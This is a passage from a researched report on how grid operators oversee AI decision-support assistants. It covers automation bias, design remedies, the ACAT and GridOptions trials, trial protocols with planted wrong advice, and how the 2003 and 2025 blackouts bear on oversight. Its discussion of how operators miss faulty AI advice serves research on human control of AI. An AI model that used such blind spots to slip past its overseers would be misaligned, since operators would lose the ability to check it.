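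The radiologists were also less willing to contradict a false "abnormal" result if the file would record their disagreement. A control-room log could create the same pressure if managers ask for reasons only when an operator rejects advice. Asking operators to explain some acceptances as well would make the two choices more equal.

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether instructions could make people check a system's assessments more. They gave 93 people, 90 percent of them full-time students, a dashboard that rated ten job applicants, and asked them to choose the best five within ten minutes. Each participant did this for two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one. One group received a warning that such systems make errors. A second group was told that data protection law made them responsible for checking the assessment, and that they would have to justify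 their choice. A control group received only basic instructions.

For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They later rated their decisions more highly but did not choose significantly better applicants. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or choices. All groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so the task left little room for improvement. People who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better, but this may be because careful people both check more and choose better.

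Other findings on responsibility are mixed. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which making people responsible for their overall performance reduced automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability on pilots, though pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Reminding operators that they are responsible for the grid takes little time, but it is a weak safeguard by itself.

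### What may be different in a control room

The radiologists had no simulator or reliability coordinator to show them that an answer was wrong, and most of Kupfer's participants had never done the job. Operators may therefore catch more errors than these experiments suggest.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Operators may face many alarms and a 15-minute deadline, and they work with the same assistant for years instead of a few sessions. Working in a team may not protect them from automation bias, because a colleague who sees the same screen and trusts the same assistant can miss the same problem. According to Kupfer and colleagues, crews in a flight simulation were as prone to this bias as people working alone.

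Experience can also cause errors. Marot and colleagues note that new operators may concentrate so narrowly on one problem that they miss new information, while experts may overlook something unusual through overconfidence. The percentages from radiology therefore can't predict an error rate for the control room. Only tests with grid operators, such as the few studies of GridOptions and of an experimental tool called ACAT, can provide one.

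### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies deal with wrong advice. They do less about missing warnings unless designers extend them for that purpose.

| Remedy | Against wrong advice | Against missing warnings | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options with evidence for and against each | Helps if the list contains a good option | None | Minutes to compare them |
| The operator's own judgment first | Gives an independent comparison | Helps if the operator also looks for problems first | Up to the length of an unaided decision |
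| Explanations | Can help or harm | None | Reading and checking |
| Visible uncertainty | Helps if it is accurate | Helps if the display shows what the software did not assess | Seconds |
| Source and age of data | Exposes old or mistaken inputs | Exposes missing data | Seconds |
| Practice with faulty advice | Teaches operators how the assistant fails | Helps if exercises include missing warnings | Training hours, but none during an emergency |

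Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own ideas by giving evidence for and against each one, rather than recommending an answer. If an operator were considering starting the Glen L generator, the assistant would show how far this would raise the voltage at Holsto, how long the start would take and which limits would still be broken. It would do the same for the alternatives.

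This keeps the operator thinking about the problem, but Miller argues for it without evidence from a trial. More detail does not always improve decisions. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw ratings on three criteria instead of one overall score. For the first job, they spent about 75 seconds longer on the overview page but did not choose significantly better. People also rely too heavily on the first information they see (anchoring), so operators may treat the option at the top of a list as a recommendation even if nobody intended it as one.

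Asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the assistant's answer keeps them from anchoring on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Kupfer and colleagues cite a hiring study in which people were more satisfied with their decisions when they studied the applicants before seeing the automated ranking.

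Making a judgement before seeing the assistant's advice is most burdensome when time is short. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. For day-ahead planning, an operator can work out a full plan before seeing the assistant's. With 15 minutes to act, naming the most serious problem first may be enough. On quiet shifts, operators could also maintain their skills by solving an ordinary overload in study mode before looking at the advice. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift for the same purpose.

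Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had wrongly labelled "normal" in the session where suspicious areas were outlined on other images. The researchers suggest that the outlines saved effort for a more careful search of the images without them. That session always came last, though, so familiarity with the images may also have helped.

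An explanation is most useful when the operator can check it quickly. If the assistant says "After the loss of line A, line B reaches 109 percent," the operator can run that contingency in study mode. "This topology has performed well in similar conditions" may be true, but it gives the operator nothing to test before the deadline.

To convey uncertainty, Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, but his mammography experiment did not test this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not, on their own, improve people's decisions. A single score also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A forecast that a line will reach between 92 and 104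 percent of its limit, depending on the wind, lets the operator know to watch the wind.

The display should also distinguish "checked, no problem found" from "not checked", because an empty task list looks the same in both cases. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, and warns that they can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Greying out areas of the map where measurements have stopped arriving would at least show the operator where to look.

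Labelling data with its source and age takes little time and helps operators catch advice based on outdated data. If a line opened five minutes ago and the recommendation uses a snapshot from 12 minutes ago, the operator can reject the recommendation without studying it. The label does not help if the snapshot is recent but wrong. Bainbridge reports a suggestion to wire the most important displays directly to the process, so that they still work if the computer fails. A control room could similarly keep some key measurements on a screen that does not depend on the assistant.

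Practice with faulty advice has better experimental support than a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control studies in which people who experienced the aid's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. They also suggest deliberately programming errors into working systems and pointing out any that users miss. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators will stop trusting it. A planted error on a live grid could also cause harm, which a training simulator avoids. The exercises should include sound advice that looks strange as well as wrong advice that looks sensible. Instructors should count good recommendations rejected as well as bad ones accepted, so that operators can't pass the exercise by rejecting everything.

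## Testing operators and the assistant together

Researchers have to give people who know the job realistic grid problems, with and without the assistant, to find out how often grid operators follow bad advice. Such trials are rare and small, partly because control rooms can seldom spare operators. The US laboratory PNNL published one in 2022 and TenneT another in 2025. Neither was designed to measure what operators do when the advice is wrong.

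### PNNL's trial of ACAT

ACAT, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool, was an early prototype that recommended remedial actions. Its developers trained it on line and transformer outages on a single grid with fixed connections. For each new problem, an algorithm compared the current generation and demand with known stable states and worked out a series of actions to reach one of them. A neural network checked whether those actions would break other limits, and the result appeared as text on a large monitor.

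*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT in a replica control room with one participant. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation. He had never used ACAT, the test grid (a standard model with 118 buses, or connection points) or its operations manual. After a training session, he worked on each of seven scenarios at least once with ACAT and once without. This took three part-days, and he never saw the same scenario twice in a day. He had one console for study mode and another that stood in for the real grid.

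The researchers scored each solution in two ways. The action penalty adds up the changes the operator made to the grid, such as starting a generator or moving its output. The system penalty adds up how far equipment was still outside its limits, so zero is the best score. The table gives results from the console that stood in for the real grid and lists the figure without ACAT first. Where the operator repeated a scenario without ACAT, the table uses his first attempt.

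| Scenario | Difficulty | Seconds, without / with ACAT | Action penalty | System penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Overloads after a line loss | Easy | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Overload after a transformer loss | Medium | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse | Medium | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
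| Voltage collapse across the west | Medium | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
| Contingency analysis fails | Hard | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

The zero in the first row marks a problem that he solved from memory after seeing it twice. He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In three of those, he used ACAT on his first attempt and worked without it a day or so later, so practice may explain the difference. In the fourth, the transformer loss, he took almost twice as long with ACAT even though he had already solved the problem without it. Overall, ACAT had no statistically significant effect on his times.

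He also made larger changes to the grid with ACAT in four scenarios. The best evidence for ACAT comes from the overloads after a line loss, where his action penalty was lower with ACAT even though he was seeing the problem for the first time. His action penalty also halved with ACAT in the transformer case, but by then he had practised, and a repeat without ACAT also lowered it, from 369 to 285.

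In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than his written procedures on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire. His average ratings there ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. The workload ratings he gave after each trial differed little with and without ACAT, but his heartbeat measurements suggested a difference in some scenarios. The time between heartbeats varies less under mental strain, and this measure suggested more strain with ACAT in three scenarios and less in one. Results for the rest were mixed or incomplete.

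### Why he often ignored the advice

The engineer said he needed more time to interpret ACAT's advice than to carry out his own solution. One reason was that ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name. He would have had to translate every recommendation before he could test it, and operators don't have time for that in an emergency. Developers could fix the naming problem with a lookup table.

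ACAT recommended load shedding (disconnecting customers) too often and increases in generation too rarely, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant. But the operator resolved the scenarios without disconnecting any customers. He felt he hadn't used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was.

Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the engineer's behaviour as disuse. Some of it may have been good judgement, since an operator should reject a plan that cuts off customers unnecessarily. The trial can't distinguish disuse from good judgement, because the researchers did not score the outcome of following each ACAT recommendation unchanged. He also often disregarded the advice, so the comparison with and without ACAT is partly between two sets of his own decisions.

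### A sound plan, changed at the last moment

In one medium scenario, losing a transformer at the Olive substation would cause voltage to collapse throughout the western region. With ACAT, the engineer found a plan in study mode that removed every violation and brought the system penalty to zero. When he carried out the plan on the other console, he skipped one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the problem needed fewer actions. The resulting penalty was 79, compared with 46 when he had worked without ACAT.

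This was one of his fastest runs, at 148 seconds compared with 289 without ACAT. He also gave his performance the highest possible rating, as he did after every scenario. Researchers who measured only speed and self-assessment would have counted this run as a success.

Software could compare the actions an operator is about to take with the plan they tested, and rerun the contingency analysis if the two differ. That would have revealed the effect of the missing reactor without blocking improvements to the plan. Forcing operators to carry out the tested plan exactly would have been a poor remedy, because in two runs without ACAT the operator departed from his study-mode plan and did better. He cut the system penalty from 112 to 8 in one run and from 82 to about 1 in the other.

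### When contingency analysis gave no answer

In the hard scenario, the loss of a 345-kilovolt line could have made the angles between two regions unstable and blacked out the whole grid. The simulator's contingency analysis also failed to reach a solution, so the engineer had to rely on the operations manual and, when it was available, ACAT. This was only his second problem of the experiment, and he worked on it first with ACAT.

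With ACAT, he finished in about 12 minutes with a system penalty of zero. On a later day, without ACAT, he took about 9 minutes, checked the state of the system more often and ended with a penalty of just under 1. Wenskovitch and colleagues say that he performed roughly the same in both runs and that his action penalty was slightly higher with ACAT, although on the console that stood in for the real grid the action penalty was 55 percent higher. They also describe his heart-rate data as similar in the two runs, but elsewhere list this scenario among those where ACAT increased his workload.

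The system penalty adds up broken operating limits, so the zero does not show whether his actions had removed the main danger, which was generators falling out of step. Only a simulation of the seconds after the line loss could show that.

After the first problem, he trusted ACAT's reliability and competence about as much as he trusted the procedures, but his trust in ACAT fell sharply after this one. Operators are most likely to want a second source of advice when their usual tool has failed, which is also when they are least able to test that advice. An assistant meant for such moments therefore needs a record of good advice that operators have already seen for themselves.

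### TenneT's study of GridOptions

TenneT tested GridOptions, its tool for finding topology changes, with all eight senior operators in the tool's user group. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sessions, which took place in the control room with one operator at a time. Each operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool, such as opening the right table or substation drawing.

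Three of the participants returned for a second session. The researchers recorded them carrying out a few broader tasks in their own way, and the participants then rated the workload and the tool's usability. The researchers had chosen two who did very well in the guided tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who did less well.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
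|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected way of working | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Nobody failed a task. Four operators completed all 11 tasks without help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. This is good evidence that TenneT's operators can use the tool. However, the researchers had laid out the correct steps in advance, so task success measures whether operators could find their way through the software, not whether they chose a good plan for the grid.

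The questionnaire behind the trust score of 69.2 mainly covered familiarity with AI tools in general, confidence in them and willingness to use them daily, so the score does not mean that operators would follow 69 percent of the tool's suggestions. The operators had little experience with AI, were neutral about relying on it and were positive about what it could do for their work.

None of the tests included poor advice, which is the study's most important gap. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further tests with poor advice and more stressful conditions. They still repeat the claim that GridOptions' lists of options reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance. The study could not test that claim, because reliance is excessive only when someone follows wrong advice.

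The recorded operators nearly always followed the same 20 steps, except that they sometimes skipped the last two (opening the substation drawing and reading the exact switching actions) because they already knew the actions. Skipping these steps saves time and does no harm when the plan is correct, but they are the steps in which an operator could notice an unfamiliar or wrong switching action.

### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

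Larger experiments are possible in industries where students can stand in for operators. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 92 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. They ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each participant trained for an hour, then had another hour to deal with three increasingly difficult equipment failures.

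The participants worked in four groups. The first had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, the second had paper procedures and alarms sorted by priority, and the third had the procedures on screen. The fourth also had an AI adviser that suggested what to do. The paper reports what the observers noticed and does not compare the groups' success rates, so it can't show whether the adviser improved decisions overall.

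Many participants who had the adviser preferred the written procedures. Some tried to follow both, became confused, thought the two conflicted, and then tended to stop using the adviser. Several did not immediately notice that it had made a suggestion, and some who followed it skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem. Grid operators would face the same difficulty if an assistant's advice used different names or a different order of steps from the manual, as ACAT's advice did with its bus numbers.

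Others turned to the adviser only when they no longer had time to work through the procedures. Amazu and colleagues see this as a sensible supporting role and recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first, then decide whether to look at the suggestion. But an operator who consults an assistant only when time is short has little time to check its advice. The experiment did not test whether these participants would have noticed bad advice.

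The study's observers interrupted participants with questions about what they understood and expected to happen next, and some participants found this intrusive when many alarms were active. Most participants got their first question after about six minutes, but those with the adviser could get one after two minutes that asked what the adviser's suggestion was about. This question may have drawn their attention to a suggestion they would otherwise have missed. A grid trial could reduce this problem by recording screens and actions during the emergency and leaving most questions until afterwards.

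### Trials and test platforms in 2025 and 2026

The largest European effort is AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic whose partners include TenneT and RTE. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress summary on the EU's research website CORDIS, reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, including protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. The summary gives no results from operators.

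The project is also building a platform on which others could run such trials. It combines the InteractiveAI interface, the Grid2Op simulator and trained agents, according to slides from AI4REALNET (2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the platform, called AINETUS, will be open source and hosted by the foundation LF Energy. If several transmission system operators used it, they could run the same cases and combine their results, which would help with the shortage of participants.

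Other recent work has not yet reached the testing stage. Koster observed TenneT's control room and asked experts for feedback on a more collaborative successor to GridOptions. The related paper *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* turns scenarios into requirements and guidelines for the interface. In the United States, PNNL plans to run tests with Amazon Web Services in the operations centre where the ACAT trial took place, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

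### Designing a better trial

A stronger trial would compare operators working alone, the assistant working alone, and the two together. Researchers need the operator-only results to tell whether the assistant helps, and the assistant-only results to tell whether operators improve its advice or make it worse. The ACAT trial left the second question open.

| Condition | What happens | What testers learn |
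|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | The team solves the case with its present tools | How good current practice is |
| Assistant alone | The simulator carries out the first recommendation unchanged | How good the advice is |
| Together, sound advice | The team may follow, change or reject it | How much good advice is lost |
| Together, wrong advice | The same, without any sign that the advice is wrong | How much bad advice gets through |
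| Together, missing warning | The assistant leaves out a problem that the contingency list contains | Whether the team still finds the problem |

No team should solve the same case twice. Testers can write each case in two versions, with the same kind of problem in different parts of the grid. Half the teams get version A with the assistant and version B without it, and the other half do the reverse. This would have prevented the ACAT engineer from solving a problem from memory.

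Wrong advice in these tests should resemble the errors that software tests have found in the assistant, such as a plan based on an outdated snapshot, or one that works now but fails after the next line loss. It should also vary in severity. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), an experiment outside the power industry, used simulated AI advice in which five of every eight suggestions were the best available, two were mediocre and one was the worst. The order varied, and participants did not learn after each decision whether they had been right.

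A grid trial could copy the graded errors, but three imperfect suggestions out of eight would soon make operators suspicious. If the assistant is usually right in service, it should usually be right in the trial, and each team should see a long run of sound advice before the first error. Operators should know that some advice may be wrong, as in service, but not when. The trial has to take place in a simulator, and the operators have to be given a full explanation afterwards.

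For a tool like GridOptions, which lists several plans, acceptance and rejection are the wrong measures. Testers can remove the best plan from the list, or put an attractive but unsafe one at the top, and then calculate

excess harm = harm of the chosen plan − harm of the best available plan

The best available plan may be one the operator could have found without the tool. If the chosen plan needs 300 MW of redispatch and the best plan needs 100 MW, the chosen plan requires 200 MW more than necessary. Experts should score both the plans the team tested in study mode and what it executed, without knowing whether the team had an assistant.

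**Workload.** Each type of error should appear both on a quiet shift and during a simulated storm with alarms, phone calls and a 15-minute deadline. If teams follow 20 percent of wrong advice on the quiet shift and 60 percent during the storm, reporting only the 40 percent average would hide the difference. Viebahn and colleagues expect people to check an AI tool more when they have little else to do, so a low-pressure test probably gives too favourable a result.

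The ACAT engineer had to play several roles himself. PNNL's replica control room has 16 consoles, and different people can act as transmission operator, reliability coordinator and power-plant operator. A full-team trial could show whether a coordinator catches a bad plan that the operator has accepted, and how long that takes. In some runs, the coordinator should use the same assistant, to test whether both people then accept the same error.

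**Repeated sessions.** Trust can change quickly, as it did after the ACAT engineer's first problem, and habits may take months to form. Testers should therefore bring the same teams back several times over perhaps half a year, and include cases without the assistant each time to see whether unaided skill declines. They should also report trainees' results separately. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) suggests that an AI assistant could help new staff learn to use simulation tools when experts have little time to mentor them. A trainee who works well with such an assistant may still be unable to manage without it, so a trial has to test trainees both with and without it.

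### Too few operators for a standard experiment

A conventional experiment can need far more people than the eight in TenneT's entire user group. For *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study of advice on choosing courses, researchers calculated that they needed 158 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, with each person in only one of six groups.

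A grid trial therefore has to test each operator or team in every condition. But people who have just caught an error are likely to trust the next recommendation less. The course-advice study used separate groups to avoid this kind of carry-over. In a grid trial, testers can vary the order of the cases and report each operator's response to the first wrong recommendation separately.

Even a perfect result from a small group would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose each of eight operators meets one wrong recommendation after a long run of sound ones, and all eight reject it. The 95 percent upper bound on the true rate of following such advice is

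1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

so operators might still follow almost a third of it. Repeating the test with the same people adds less information than it seems to, because someone who checks carefully once will probably do so again. If each of the eight operators faces five wrong recommendations, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the 40 decisions carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. Combining results from several transmission system operators would help more than adding cases at one of them.

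### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose a trial includes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the operators follow 88 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. They accept 94 percent of the advice overall, but they also follow 60 percent of the wrong advice. A vendor could truthfully report only the first figure, which would make the tool look useful and the crew look confident.

Crews that behave very differently can have the same acceptance rate.

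| Crew | Right advice followed, out of 90 | Wrong advice followed, out of 10 | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew in the example | 88 | 6 | 94% |
| A crew that catches more errors | 90 | 4 | 94% |
| A crew that catches none | 84 | 10 | 94% |

A test report should therefore give two rates: the share of right advice that operators followed and the share of wrong advice that they followed. For the crew in the example, these are 98 percent and 60 percent. The crew would have been right 90 times if it had followed every recommendation. Checking the advice raised that to only 92, assuming that each rejected wrong recommendation led to a good decision and each rejected right one to a bad decision.

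These rates still don't show how many errors the assistant caused, because the operators might have made some of them anyway. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on drone security, deals with this by recording people's decisions before and after they see the advice. Suppose the invented trial did the same, and that before seeing the advice, the operators had the right plan in 70 of the 90 cases where the assistant was right and in 8 of the 10 where it was wrong.

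| The assistant's advice | The operators' first plan | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | All 70 right |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 18 switched to the right plan, 2 stayed wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 4 kept the right plan, 4 switched to the wrong one |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Both followed the wrong advice |

The assistant corrected 18 errors and caused 4, which raised the number of right decisions from 78 to 92. It would still do more harm than good if each correction only saved some redispatch and one of the new errors disconnected a city.

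Asking operators for their own plan before they see the assistant's advice can itself reduce over-reliance. Testers should therefore ask for it in only some cases and compare how often operators follow wrong advice with and without the request.

The 60 percent is also a rough estimate. With only 10 wrong recommendations, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 percent even if every decision were independent. The 94 percent acceptance rate looks much more precise only because it draws on all 100 cases, most of which tested something easier.

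## Overseeing the assistant during a contingency

Operators most want advice just after a grid failure, which is also when the advice is least certain. A failure can push the grid outside the conditions in the assistant's training data, sometimes into a state nobody has seen before. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European transmission system operators, describes the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids as the first of its kind. An assistant trained on records of earlier European blackouts would have had no similar case to learn from.

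Measurements also become harder to interpret. In the first minute of that event, demand on Spain's local networks seemed to rise by about 317 MW. An operator would have had seconds to interpret such readings. Five months later, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, investigators still could not tell whether customers had used more power, small rooftop solar systems had disconnected, or both. They also had a reading of 435.4 kilovolts from when a line disconnected, but the loss of generation may already have affected it.

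Calculations can fail, as the contingency analysis did in the hardest ACAT scenario. The grid also keeps changing while several operators work on it at once, and Marot and colleagues note that operators find this hard to coordinate even with shared displays. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) lists more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control in Spain that morning. If 100 actions were spread evenly between 9:00 and 12:32, there would be one about every two minutes. Control-room analysis typically runs every five or ten minutes, so most results would have described a grid that had already changed. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for the review, but its list of actions comes from the European investigators' factual report.

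Two blackouts show how these problems affect oversight. Neither investigation lists AI among the causes, and nobody can say whether an assistant would have prevented either one.

### August 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to Ohio in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The utility FirstEnergy ran the local grid, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. Both lost important software that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

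| Time | Monitoring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimate no longer matches the measurements, and an analyst turns off its automatic runs to repair it | |
| About 13:00 | The analyst fixes the problem but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on | |
| 14:02 | MISO's model does not register the line loss | A line in southern Ohio disconnects |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop | |
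| About 14:40 | MISO restarts the estimator, which cannot solve because its model still includes the lost line | |
| 15:05 | | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects at 44% of its rating |
| 15:32 | | A second one does the same at 88% |
| 15:41 | | A third follows at 93% |
| About 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators realise that their computers are not updating | |
| 16:04 | MISO's estimator runs automatically again | |
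| 16:06 | | A fourth line disconnects from overload and the cascade begins |

FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of new alarms to mean that the grid was quiet. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators found no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed, and they restarted one at 15:08 but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

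The grid met the N-1 rule until the first tree contact at 15:05, so the operators had an hour before the cascade. The task force found that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout, but the operators did not know they needed to act.

An assistant that reads the same alarms and the same state estimate would fail when they do. It therefore needs a regular test signal that runs all the way from the incoming measurements to the screen, which should show when the test last succeeded. If the signal stops, the operators know they can't rely on an empty task list. They should also check whether the screen is correct when a phone call contradicts it. MISO's mistake suggests that the screen should also show prominently when someone has switched a tool off.

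### April 2025: from a normal reading to a blackout in 84 seconds

Operators had far less time during the blackout in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the official investigation, gives the main times. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems add details.

| Time | What happened | What operators did or could still do |
|---|---|---|
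| From about 9:00 | Voltage becomes more variable | Switch reactors and lines, or request more generation |
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid | They cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage is below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, then starts to rise | Connect reactors by hand, if someone decides at once |
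| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | Almost nothing by hand |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnects in several regions | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses | Restore supply |

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, which raised the voltage. Protection equipment then disconnected plants because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection reduced absorption further. Only 22 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the loss of synchronism.

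The operators had reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the power swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. According to ENTSO-E, the operators had no time to connect the rest because they had to switch it manually. The Energy Policy Research Group at Cambridge (EPRG, 2026) adds that transformers that adjust voltage automatically do so after a deliberate delay, to avoid unnecessary operation.

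An even slower remedy was to bring on more conventional generation in the south. Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos write in *The Iberian blackout* that the Spanish operators ordered it at about 12:26 and expected it within an hour and a half. The grid collapsed seven minutes after the order. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they would have had to be ready before 12:32.

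The usual voltage display gave little warning of the first large loss. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within normal limits, but its protection had reacted to the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. The panel also found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Any contingency analysis that assumed correct settings, including one run by an assistant, would have shown those plants staying connected.

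### A competition that rewards asking for help

An operator can take over in time only if the assistant warns them before it runs out of good options. The 2021 edition of RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competition tested whether agents could do this. The agents ran the grid as in earlier editions, but could also raise an alarm and name which of three areas they expected trouble in. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust*.

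The rules limit an agent's alarms with a budget that represents the operator's attention. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget grows by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait 16 hours to raise another. This stops it from raising alarms constantly to cover every possible failure.

An agent that avoids a blackout gets the full 100 points for the scenario. If there is a blackout, an alarm counts only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. The organisers chose 35 minutes as ideal, to give an operator time for a more complex study. An agent with no valid alarm before a blackout gets −200. For a valid alarm L minutes before the blackout, the paper gives the score as

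100 · (1 − |35 − L| / 25) · F

where F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. The published scores do not fit this formula, but they do fit a version that squares the timing error:

100 · (1 − ((35 − L) / 25)²) · F

| Warning time | Formula in the paper, right area | Squared version, right area | Squared version, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 64 | 42.7 |
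| 35 minutes | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 80 | 96 | 64 |
| 45 minutes | 60 | 84 | 56 |

The results of the two best agents include all five values in the last column. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Only one of these nine warnings scored 100. The other eight scores match those for a wrong area, although random guessing would have picked the right area about three times in nine. Nine cases are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but they give an operator little reason to check the agent's chosen area first.

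In the seven blackouts without a valid warning, the agents raised six alarms only 10 minutes ahead and one 75 minutes ahead. The late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which the agents could not foresee.

### False alarms and the time to take over

The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 132 days that its simulated grid stayed up. Five blackouts had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, because the agent could have averted the danger after raising them. But an operator would still have seen most alarms followed by no blackout.

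The two agents also differed in when they raised an alarm. The winner first searched up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would remove an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more quickly to any overload. It had too little budget left for an alarm 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

The organisers also tried simple alarm rules. One raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. They tested it over 24 month-long scenarios, first with an agent that took no action and then with one that searched for remedies by simulation. A second version of the rule also simulated the loss of lines that the competition's opponent might attack.

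| Agent | Valid warnings, simple rule | Valid warnings, with simulated line losses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for remedies | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

All of these scenarios ended in a blackout, and the rules predicted the more capable agent's blackouts less often. That agent solves many of the problems that the rules detect, so the rules use up the attention budget on problems it can handle alone. The remaining blackouts tend to be sudden or complicated. A more capable assistant may therefore need the operator's help less often but give less warning when it does.

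No operator took part in the competition, so the results show when the agents raised alarms but not whether a person could then have saved the grid. The 35 minutes is also an assumption, though it is close to the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's process operators allowed themselves before a shift.

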